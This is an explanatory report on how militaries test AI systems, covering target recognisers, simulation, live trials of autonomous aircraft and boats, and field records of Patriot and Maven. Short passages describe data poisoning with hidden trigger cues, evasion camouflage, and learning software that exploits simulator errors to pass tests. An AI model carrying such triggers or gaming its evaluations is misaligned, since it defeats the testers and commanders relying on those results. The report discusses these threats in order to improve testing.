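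Viewing angle had a large effect by itself. Shaya trained each network on the same number of images but varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. However, the networks had only 230 images of each vehicle, and a much larger collection might reduce the drop in accuracy.

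Gaps in a target recogniser's image library produced the most worrying result. Shaya trained networks with images of most vehicles at the test angle but left some out. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the omitted vehicles was 9%, compared with 22% when no vehicle had images at the test angle. The networks misidentified almost 90% of the omitted vehicles' images as vehicles they had been trained on at that angle. A user would see a system that worked well on most vehicles and confidently misnamed the rest. As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests using the radar's known angle to send an image to an analyst whenever the nearest library image is too far away.

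Similar difficulties arise with ordinary cameras. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors trained on civilian images. The test set contained 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles, filmed at military sites in France and near Kongsberg in Norway. Only the project's partners had access to the frames, so none of the models could have been trained on them.

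The best detector reached an average precision of 29%. This measure combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, and a detection counts only if the model's box overlaps the true one by at least half. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5% to 27.1% but lowered its score on ground-level images from 26.9% to 18.9%. No detector reached 10% on small objects seen from the air under a stricter version of the measure.

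Some of these scores understate the detectors' accuracy. Human labellers included the gun barrel when drawing a box around a tank, while the models left it out, so a correct detection could be scored as a miss. But the task was easier than a real one because the test merged tanks, buses and cars into one class. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the test cannot separate the effect of location from that of viewpoint. The low scores on this simplified task still seem to make a strong case for training on military images.

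Weather tests often change one condition at a time. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), an older detector scored 79% on an ordinary vehicle in fog, and at least 90% at noon, at sunset, at night and in rain. But a detector that works in light fog by day and on clear nights may still fail on a foggy night. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a better design for finding such limits, which keeps the road scenes fixed, varies weather and light together, and maps the combinations in which a detector meets a required score. Such a map could define the operating domain more clearly for commanders than a list of separate limits.

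Armed forces often have few images of enemy equipment, so developers make synthetic ones. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding synthetic images to real ones clearly improved detection. Replacing real images with synthetic ones is riskier. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) notes that models trained on synthetic images often lose much of their performance on real ones. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites a direct comparison in which models trained on generated images consistently did worse than models trained on real ones.

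According to the guidebook, such losses are hard to predict because a model picks up correlations in its training images, and nobody knows beforehand which it will use. Testers can compare the statistics of real and synthetic images and watch for scores that diverge. Synthetic data needs the same caution in testing, because the manual allows it in the independent set. If the same software produced the training and test images, a model could pass by recognising the software's quirks. Testers should at least report scores on real and synthetic images separately.

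### Testing against an opponent

Unlike weather, an enemy will look for a model's weaknesses, and can attack it through evasion or poisoning. Evasion means deceiving a model while it is in use, for example with surface patterns that make a vehicle harder to detect. Poisoning means tampering with the data that developers use for training, validation or testing.

Ordinary held-out data are weak evidence that a model is safe from poisoning or evasion. A poisoned model may behave normally until it receives an input containing a particular cue, and a clean test set may not contain that cue. Testers therefore also need to know where the training data came from and who could have altered them. A random sample of recordings gives the wrong failure rate for evasion, as it did for the gun with one weak approach path.

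The guidebook recommends adversarial searches, which look for inputs that cause failures by using each test's result to choose the next test. Automated search tools need an approved simulation to run in. The outcome also depends on the testers' effort, skill and knowledge of the model. If a team fails to deceive the gun's model after a week, a buyer should know how skilled the team was and how much it knew about the model before relying on the result.

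### Language models that plan and advise

A plan to resupply a brigade can be good, wasteful, illegal or impossible in many ways, so it is harder to score than a recogniser's label, which is either right or wrong. The guidebook points out that people often use generative models for tasks the developers did not train them to do, so testers have to find out which tasks a model is reliable for as well as how well it does them. It calls the testing of generative AI "still in its infancy".

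Holding data out is also difficult because developers train large language models on enormous collections of text, which may include any published test. To avoid this problem, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is building a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

The Pentagon's 2024 manual does not cover generative AI, but the department has begun using it before issuing a new one. GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work in August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Security tests are necessary, but a tool that protects its users' data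 can still give them bad advice.

In 2024 the department's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Scale AI a one-year contract to build test sets for military tasks, such as organising the findings of after-action reports (DefenseScoop, 2024). The office then worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit organisation, on a trial of three language models in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts took part (Fox, *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*). They found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities (DefenseScoop, *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*, 2025). Because the participants were looking for failures, the total cannot be used to calculate an error rate for ordinary use, but the findings give later testers specific failures to check for.

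The Air Force has tested AI planning in exercises, including one near Las Vegas in 2025 in which companies and Air Force programmers used AI to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that an algorithm produced a course of action in 10 seconds, while a human took 16 minutes, but that the algorithm's results were not always workable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also describes bad or nonsensical options that people had to catch.

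The time saved depends on that checking. Suppose half the AI's plans are unworkable and an officer needs five minutes to check each one. Producing a workable plan would then take a little over ten minutes on average, which is still faster than 16 minutes but far short of the hundredfold gain that the raw times suggest. If officers skipped the check, half the plans they passed on would be unworkable.

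Researchers outside the Pentagon have built benchmarks too. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions and found severe gaps. Open-source models reasoned much worse when the terrain was complex or one side was far stronger than the other. These results date from March 2026 and newer models may do better, but the scenarios are still useful for comparing them. *MA-Bench* (2026), published in October, measures operational planning.

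Testers could split the grading of a system like the logistics planner between software and experienced staff officers. Software can check whether a truck is overloaded, whether the fuel lasts and whether a bridge can bear the weight. The officers can judge the rest, ideally without knowing whether a plan came from the model or from people. Using a second language model as the judge is cheaper, but testers then have to check its judgments against those of human experts.

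Each scenario also needs several runs, because a language model may give a different plan each time. A model that produces a workable plan nine times in ten has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰). A single run per scenario would show the average success rate across scenarios, but not how often the same request leads to both good and bad plans.

In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) announced plans for a second edition of the official guidebook that would cover generative AI and reinforcement learning.

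### What a dataset leaves out

Recorded data does not change in response to what the system does. In combat, a second drone may come in from behind when the gun turns towards the first, but in recorded video the second drone flies the same path whatever the gun does. A test on recorded data can therefore check each label separately and still miss a mistake that results from a series of reasonable actions.

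The model is also only one part of the system. A camera may shake when the gun fires, or a label may arrive half a second too late to be useful. With some commercial products, the government cannot run the model separately. In that case, the guidebook advises testers to look for typical machine-learning failures in the behaviour of the complete system, and to simulate the cases that are hardest to stage.

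Tests on held-out data also leave out the people who operate the system. A dataset can help predict how many false alarms a mine-hunting vehicle will raise, but not how carefully a tired crew will check them or whether a gun's operator will notice that a high-confidence label is wrong.

The data does not include conditions that nobody foresaw. Testers can add these to the independent set if monitoring after delivery detects them, but the first recording of a new kind of drone may come from its first attack.

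## What simulation and live trials show

A simulation can respond to what the counter-drone gun does, which recorded video cannot. Testers can run the gun's software in a computer-generated world and repeat an attack thousands of times without firing a round. A range trial uses a real gun, real drones and real weather, and an exercise adds soldiers, other units and a mission. Each step makes the test more realistic but slower and more expensive, so testers get fewer runs.

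### How testers validate a simulation

The Pentagon requires three steps before testers rely on a simulation. Verification establishes that programmers built the model as designed. Validation compares the model's results with the real world. Accreditation is an official's decision that the simulation is good enough for a particular purpose.

Suppose the gun's simulator predicts that its camera will detect a small drone at 2,000 metres in clear weather and 1,500 metres in rain. In live trials the averages are 1,960 and 1,100 metres. The simulator is accurate in clear weather but overestimates the range in rain by more than a third, so an official might accredit it for clear weather only. If testers had averaged the results across both conditions, they would have compared a prediction of 1,750 metres with a result of 1,530 and missed how large the error is in rain.

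This comparison also needs enough live runs. If the detection distance typically varies by 200 metres from run to run, four runs estimate the true average to within about 320 metres, with 95% confidence. Twenty-five runs narrow that to about 80 metres. With only four, a simulator that is wrong by 300 metres could pass because testers could attribute the gap to chance. Testers should decide beforehand how large an error they can tolerate, then run enough live trials to show that the real error is smaller.

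DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the office rejected one test plan and one master plan during the year because the programmes lacked the resources to validate and accredit their simulations. The office approved 87 test plans and 28 master plans or strategies in the same period.

Validation is hardest where testers need simulation most. The US Navy and Air Force use the Joint Simulation Environment for tests and training that involve enemy systems too complex, numerous or secret for their main ranges. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for adding more aircraft, emitters and weapons to the simulation so that it can represent the first night of a war with a major power. Nobody has live data from such a night to compare with the simulation's results. Testers can check parts of the simulation, such as one radar tracking one aircraft, but the simulated battle could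 still be wrong even if each part is accurate.

Enemy equipment also changes. DOT&E reports that rival powers develop weapons faster than the United States develops validated, detailed models of them. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community.

### Why behaviour learned in simulation can fail on hardware

Engineers call the difference between a simulated world and the real one the reality gap. It affects all simulation but is especially troublesome when a system learns by trial and error in the simulator. Suppose a simulated gun mount turns the instant the software commands it, while the real mount takes a tenth of a second to respond. Software that learned to aim with the simulated mount may swing the real one past the target, correct too late and swing past it again.

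A learning system can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. If simulated drones always turn left when the gun fires at them, the software may learn to aim to the left. This raises its score in the simulator but doesn't make it any better at hitting real drones.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes several practical causes of the gap. Game engines used for simulation, such as Unity and Unreal Engine, represent rotation differently, which complicates linking them to real equipment. Accurate models of forces and motion take more computing time. Some decision software runs properly only at normal speed, so testers must give up either realism or the ability to run tests faster than real time, one of simulation's main advantages. Suppliers may also withhold the software or technical documents needed to connect a system to a simulator, unless the contract requires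 them to provide these.

Developers can vary the simulator's settings during training, a method called domain randomisation. If the delay in the gun mount changes from run to run, the software cannot rely on a single value. The method helps with quantities that engineers know to be uncertain, but not with effects missing from the simulator.

The department also recommends running the system's actual software in the simulation and using independent, government-owned simulators. An independent simulator is particularly useful for testing learned behaviour, because a system that exploits errors in its training simulator will pass a test in the same simulator.

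### The Pentagon's method for autonomous systems

The guidebook, from September 2025, covers autonomous systems that act physically. It therefore applies to the counter-drone gun and the mine-hunting vehicle but not to the logistics planner, which only gives advice. It starts from a trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Methods that examine huge numbers of situations have to simplify them, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many situations. The Department of Defense therefore combines several kinds of test:

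| Test | What is real | Question it could answer about the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulation | The decision software | In which situations does it choose badly? |
| Processor in the loop | The software and the onboard computer | Does it decide in time? |
| Operator in the loop | The software, the computer and the operators | Do operators trust it as much as it deserves? |
| Live, virtual and constructive | The whole gun, facing simulated drones | Can it handle an attack too large or dangerous to stage? |
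| Live developmental trial | The gun and its targets, on a closed range | Does the complete system work in planned conditions? |
| Operational test | The gun and typical users, in an exercise or wargame | Does it help the unit carry out its mission? |

The process begins while officials are still writing the requirements. These should specify which decisions the gun must make, what information it needs to make them, how to tell a good decision from a bad one, and the conditions in which it must decide. Testers take part at this stage so they can object to any requirement that can't be tested.

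Testers then run one component, such as the recognition model and its camera, through large batches of simulated situations. Powerful computers can run trillions of them, and one trillion would cover each of the gun's almost ten million combinations of conditions about 100,000 times. The results show where the component almost always works, where it almost always fails and where the outcome is uncertain. The department advises testers to use their expensive trials on the uncertain cases, since a trial with a predictable result provides little new evidence.

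Next, testers compare the expensive trials with the simulation. If they disagree, the usual cause is a wrong assumption or a faulty model in the simulation, so testers correct the simulation and rerun the large batches. If they agree, testers add another component, such as the tracking software, or make the conditions harder, and repeat the cycle until they are testing the whole gun. Testing components together matters because some behaviour appears only when they interact in realistic surroundings. At the end, the test team combines all the results into an assurance case for the official who decides on certification. A validated run-time monitor can reduce the evidence this official needs.

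The department expects the savings from fewer late repairs and full-system tests to outweigh the cost of this process. That seems plausible, but a flaw in the simulator could hide a failure in the system. Suppose the simulator renders gulls so cleanly that the recognition model never mistakes one for a drone. Testers would class gulls as predictable and might never try real ones. A few live trials, chosen at random from the conditions classed as predictable, would help catch such mistakes. Testers also need new live runs after correcting a simulator, because agreement with the runs used for the correction is weak evidence that the simulator will predict others.

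The guidebook is inconsistent about how much simulation can cover. In one place it says simulation addresses "all operational conditions and edge cases", but in another it says an autonomous system has too many possible interactions with the world to manage. The more cautious statement is more convincing, because a simulation contains only what someone thought to put in it.

### Mixing live and simulated forces

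Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real people using real equipment (live), real people using simulated equipment (virtual) and simulated people using simulated equipment (constructive). For example, a crew with a real gun might face two real drones, five simulated drones flown by pilots and forty simulated drones controlled by a computer.

This lets testers put a real crew and real hardware under the pressure of a mass attack without buying and launching 47 drones. What they learn depends on where the simulated drones enter the system. If testers add them to the tracking software, the gun's radar and camera are not used to find them, so the trial can show how the crew and software choose among many targets, but not whether the sensors would have detected them.

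Testers still need fully live tests alongside mixed ones. DOT&E argues that testers must combine digital models with live data to validate and update the models. The Department of Defense similarly describes simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement, and warns that overreliance on it can lead to unexpected real-world performance.

### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The US military has published an unusual amount about how one machine-learning system moved from a simulator to an aircraft. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator. However, the program received exact data on its opponent's position, which a pilot in combat has to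 work out by eye and from sensors.

Less than three years after those simulated fights, software from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme was flying a real jet, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023). In early December 2022 developers loaded their programs into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and flew it several times over several days. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, called this the first use of machine-learning agents to control the flight path of fighter aircraft (DefenseScoop, 2024).

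The team made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second, so it mattered that the team flew the safer manoeuvres first and could stop there if the software behaved strangely.

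Safety pilots sat in the X-62A with a switch that would turn the software off, but they never had to take over during the dogfights, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. This is good evidence about those flights, but it does not give a useful failure rate. Even 21 flights of a single unchanged program without a takeover would show with 95% confidence only that a pilot would have to take over on fewer than about 13% of flights.

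The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the team learned to adapt the AI programs quickly and load new ones, sometimes while the jet was in the air. This speed let developers correct differences between the simulator and the aircraft within days instead of months. But results from an early flight may not apply to the software used on a later one.

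Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said its purpose was "to demonstrate we can safely test these AI agents" in air combat. The programme succeeded by that standard, since the team flew real dogfights with learned software and nobody was hurt. The flights did not establish that the software was better than a human pilot. Hefron and Valpiani said that it performed well but declined to say how often it won. The flights provide much less evidence of how the software would perform without a safety pilot, against several opponents or against a pilot free to try anything.

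It also left open how to certify learned flight control. Valpiani told Breaking Defense that no pathway yet existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The Air Force has since been adapting more F-16s for AI tests under the VENOM programme. This should provide more flights, but flights alone will not establish what evidence a certifying authority should accept.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft now in test

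The Air Force's next step is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a family of uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. The first two are the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. Losey (2025), in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*, reported that Anduril emphasised its aircraft's semiautonomous piloting when flight tests began. Rogoway (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*, reported that this competing design had also flown by early October 2026.

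The trials have gradually added crewed aircraft and weapons. By September 2026 the YFQ-42A was flying alongside crewed fighters, although Trevithick (2026) wrote in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that actual teaming trials were still to come. In October an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A from the cockpit for the first time. This matters because F-22 pilots are to be the first to direct the drones from the air, as Trevithick (2026) explained in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*.

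The YFQ-42A then fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert. Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December, in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, that the target was digital. A real launch at a digital target can show that the missile leaves the bay safely, but not that it would hit an enemy aircraft that manoeuvres, jams the missile's radar and releases decoys.

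The Air Force planned to bring the drones into Emerald Flag, a large exercise. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described it as a completely new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the drones are taking part in their largest evaluations to date. These larger trials should be more informative than the individual milestones, because a first success shows that a task is possible but not how reliably the aircraft can do it.

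### Trials that went wrong

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off California to showcase the Pentagon's leading autonomous drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and identified the builders as rivals Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat approached at high speed and hit a wave just before it rode up onto the other.

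A few weeks earlier, during a separate test, a BlackSea vessel under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain fell into the water, and rescuers pulled him out. He declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the autonomy software suppliers. L3Harris said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

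This explanation comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy has not confirmed it. If it is right, testing each company's software alone could easily have missed the problem, because the failure lay partly in how the products worked together. Three months before the collision, the Navy office buying the boats publicly praised a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's vessels, but such a demonstration is weak evidence of what will happen when another company's boat stops in the way.

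Anduril's failures have had similar publicity. In May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats using its Lattice software stopped automatically because they did not follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. In November one of the company's Altius drones nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground after an aircraft released it over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* attributes both accounts to an Air Force test summary. An Anduril Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, had also crashed in January during US Army training near Hohenfels in Germany, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

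Anduril blamed the Ghost X crash on a rotor problem. Its spokesperson, Shannon Prior, told The Defense Post that the recent crashes were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, and that the company deliberately pushes prototypes to their limits. This is a reasonable defence of testing, since engineers who never see a failure may be making their trials too easy, but a weaker defence of the product. To judge how isolated the crashes were, a buyer would need to know how many tests failed, which versions were tested and how demanding the tests were.

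The Ghost X crash reveals little about learned software, because a broken rotor would bring down a drone with or without AI. The boats that stopped themselves are more relevant. Stopping is often sensible when software cannot interpret its situation, but the collision off California happened because a stationary boat was in another's path. Testers therefore have to examine both whether a system stops and what happens around it afterwards.

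### What a range adds and leaves out

These trials revealed problems that tests on recorded data could not have found, because those tests don't expose a system to tow ropes or waves. Live trials also subject hardware to heat, vibration and lost signals, connect products from different suppliers, and involve people who may follow the wrong procedure.

But range trials are also artificial. In a live developmental trial, the test team controls what the system encounters. An opposing pilot who follows a script will not look for the one approach path in 1,000 that confuses the gun. Testers can instead give a separate team drones and a few days to get past the gun in any way it likes. This is more realistic, but the runs are harder to repeat and to compare with the simulator.

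Realistic targets are scarce. DOT&E reports that the US Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft to play the enemy when it tests air-defence sensors, and has to borrow them from the other services. The office finds that modern American and foreign weapons reach far beyond the airspace over the open-air ranges. For uncrewed systems, it wants ranges where many can operate together safely, with enough radio spectrum and enough instruments to record their effects. It also recommends a synthetic range for autonomous systems that would connect real hardware and software to simulated conditions.

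Safety rules keep some of the most important cases out of live trials. No range officer would let an armed gun in automatic mode track a helicopter with people aboard, although shooting one down is the worst mistake the gun could make. Testers can instead disconnect the firing circuit and record whether the software would have fired, or use an uncrewed target with the radar and heat signature of a helicopter.

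CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because losing an uncrewed vehicle does not endanger lives in the same way as losing a crewed one. That could allow harder and more frequent trials. The argument is strongest when the test range is empty, but people are often near uncrewed systems, especially during launch, towing and recovery, as in the case of the capsized support boat.

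CNAS also warns that technical measures of a component or system may not correspond directly to its performance in operations. For example, a better detection score may not help a gun crew if the display is too cluttered to read, and operational tests exist to find such problems.

### What DOT&E has found in operational tests

Even official operational tests often fall short of realistic conditions. In its report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Some programmes had fielded systems early without operational testing, and others had tested equipment unlike the version they fielded. Other causes included poor simulations, too little data, and ranges or instruments that could not support realistic trials. These figures cover all kinds of weapons and equipment, not just systems with AI.

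The systems themselves also had many problems:

| DOT&E's judgement | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

An effective system can carry out its missions in realistic conditions, and a suitable one is reliable, safe and usable enough for service. The 2025 numbers are small. If the long-run rate of effectiveness had not changed, chance alone would produce four or fewer effective systems out of 11 about one time in five. The drop in suitability is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce one that large about one time in 17. The mix of systems also changes from year to year, which may affect both results. In ten of its 28 system reports, DOT&E had too little data to judge effectiveness, suitability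 or survivability fully, as is common when a service fields equipment early.

The MQ-25 Stingray illustrates the problem of relying on a prototype. This uncrewed aircraft, which crews direct from a control station, will fly from aircraft carriers to refuel other planes. The Navy planned to base its initial production decision partly on flights Boeing made with its own prototype between 2019 and 2021. DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* judged this assessment inadequate. The prototype had a different internal structure, fuel system, communications and network design, and Boeing flew it from its own ground station instead of the Lockheed Martin one planned for the fleet. DOT&E also had not observed the flights.

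DOT&E concluded that it had too little data to evaluate the MQ-25. It recommended an operational assessment with production-like aircraft, including flights from a carrier, and noted that such an assessment traditionally informs the production decision. The Pentagon's inspector general had recommended that the Navy either delay production until the programme had done enough testing or update its risk documents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray*, the Navy replied that it had updated the risk assessment and delayed its milestones.

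The Navy's first MQ-25A made its first flight on 25 April 2026 (U.S. Navy, *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation*, 2026). On 19 May, 24 days later, the acting Navy secretary announced approval for initial production, starting with three aircraft (Lobeda, *Navy's MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval*, 2026). That left almost no time for the carrier flights DOT&E wanted. Buying only three aircraft limits the cost of a mistake, and the Navy can still complete the assessment before the aircraft enters service. But the approval cannot have rested on much flight evidence from the aircraft the Navy is actually buying.

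Programmes meant to move faster can also produce operational evidence late. The Army is using a rapid prototyping scheme to develop drones that helicopters and other aircraft launch in flight. DOT&E's *Future Unmanned Aircraft System* reports that the programme was extended from three years to five, which moved its operational demonstration to the last quarter of fiscal year 2026.

### Whether operators catch the machine's mistakes

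Operational tests can also measure how well people supervise a machine. In simulated cockpits, psychologists have observed automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Those results don't show how often a gun's crew will confirm a shot at a friendly helicopter, because that would depend on the crew's training, display and time to decide.

The Department of Defense acknowledges that its models and measures for teams of humans and autonomous systems are neither comprehensive nor mature. DOT&E wants testers to measure workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to measure them. Surveys are less useful for detecting over-trust, because a crew that never noticed a gun's mistakes may report that its confidence in the gun is justified.

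Testers can measure over-trust directly by putting deliberate errors into a simulator. They might show a crew 100 correct targets and ten friendly aircraft mislabelled as hostile, and record how many of each the crew approves. They need both numbers because an operator who rejects every shot catches all the errors but leaves the base undefended.

The same method can compare two displays. Suppose operators catch 60% of errors when they see only the software's red symbol and 80% when they also see the camera picture. Testers need about 80 errors with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Showing ten errors to each of eight crews would reach that number, but the results would give less information than 80 independent ones because a careless crew will miss several.

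A test with frequent errors may also make the human check look better than it is. A crew that sees a wrong label in one of every 11 engagements soon learns to check, but the same crew may confirm shots almost automatically after months in which the gun has been wrong once in 1,000 engagements. Testers can make the errors rarer, but at one in 100 they would need 8,000 simulated engagements to show 80 errors. At a minute each, that is more than 130 hours of crew time for a single display.

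## What systems in use reveal

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, almost every aircraft overhead was friendly, and Patriot crews had to notice the rare times when the system was wrong. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, before weapons used machine learning. Its record still matters because official investigators explained publicly how an automated weapon that worked well against its intended targets shot down friendly aircraft.

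### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and stopped eight and probably the ninth. But they also fired on two coalition aircraft, killing three people. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

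Two of these 11 engagements were therefore mistakes. But the coalition made about 41,000 flights, so the rate was only one mistake per 20,500 flights. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was lower than that, testers would have had to fly friendly aircraft past Patriot batteries about 61,000 times without a shoot-down, which no test programme could afford.

Exercises did still reveal the weak component before the war, but the armed forces fielded it anyway. "Identification friend or foe" equipment sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The board found that the encrypted version performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes the same admission from an Army briefing about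 earlier tests and exercises in the region.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its crew of two. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British inquiry, which found that several faults had combined. The rules for classifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not answer the identification signal, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

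The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and saw less of the air traffic around them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew broke no rules, and US Central Command also found that they had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, according to FlightGlobal.

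Human approval gave little protection because almost everything the Patriot crew knew about the Tornado came from the system they were supposed to be checking. The Defense Science Board also found that the design did not suit the war. Patriot was largely automatic to cope with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced a handful of missiles among thousands of friendly flights.

The Army briefing recommended manual operation, and the board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. This trades one risk for another, because crews may respond more slowly and let missiles through in a mass attack. Commanders need to be able to change the mode when the threat changes, and testers need to test every mode with a realistic number of friendly aircraft.

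### Maven's accuracy in the field

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, trains models to find people, vehicles and other objects in images from drones and satellites. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that shows these detections on a map with other intelligence and helps users choose weapons.

The first users of Maven were special operations troops in Somalia, who found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. During one raid, a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. More than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. That error rate may be tolerable when an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a second and would otherwise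 watch hours of empty video, but it would be unacceptable in a weapon that fired at whatever the model detected.

The best-known accuracy figures date from 2024. York (2024), in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article, cites Bloomberg's report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven and 30% for Maven in snow. York does not give the number of images. If soldiers and software had each judged 50 images, the 24-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance, but with ten images each, chance would be a plausible explanation. York also gives no score for soldiers in snow, so readers cannot tell how much of Maven's drop came from the model and how much from images too hard for anyone to identify.

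The drop fits what happened when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that Maven's models were initially poorly suited to snow and tanks. American personnel gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the models overnight, using images of the column of Russian armour heading for Kyiv. By May, according to Kraus, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day. That count does not measure how many Maven's users got right. Operations had exposed a gap in the training data, and engineers reduced it much faster than an ordinary procurement programme could have.

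CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven now has about 80,000 users, up from 20,000 in May 2025. It now includes large language models, and in March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a programme of record, with its own budget line. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's finding that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, while the ability to cross-check those targets was eroding.

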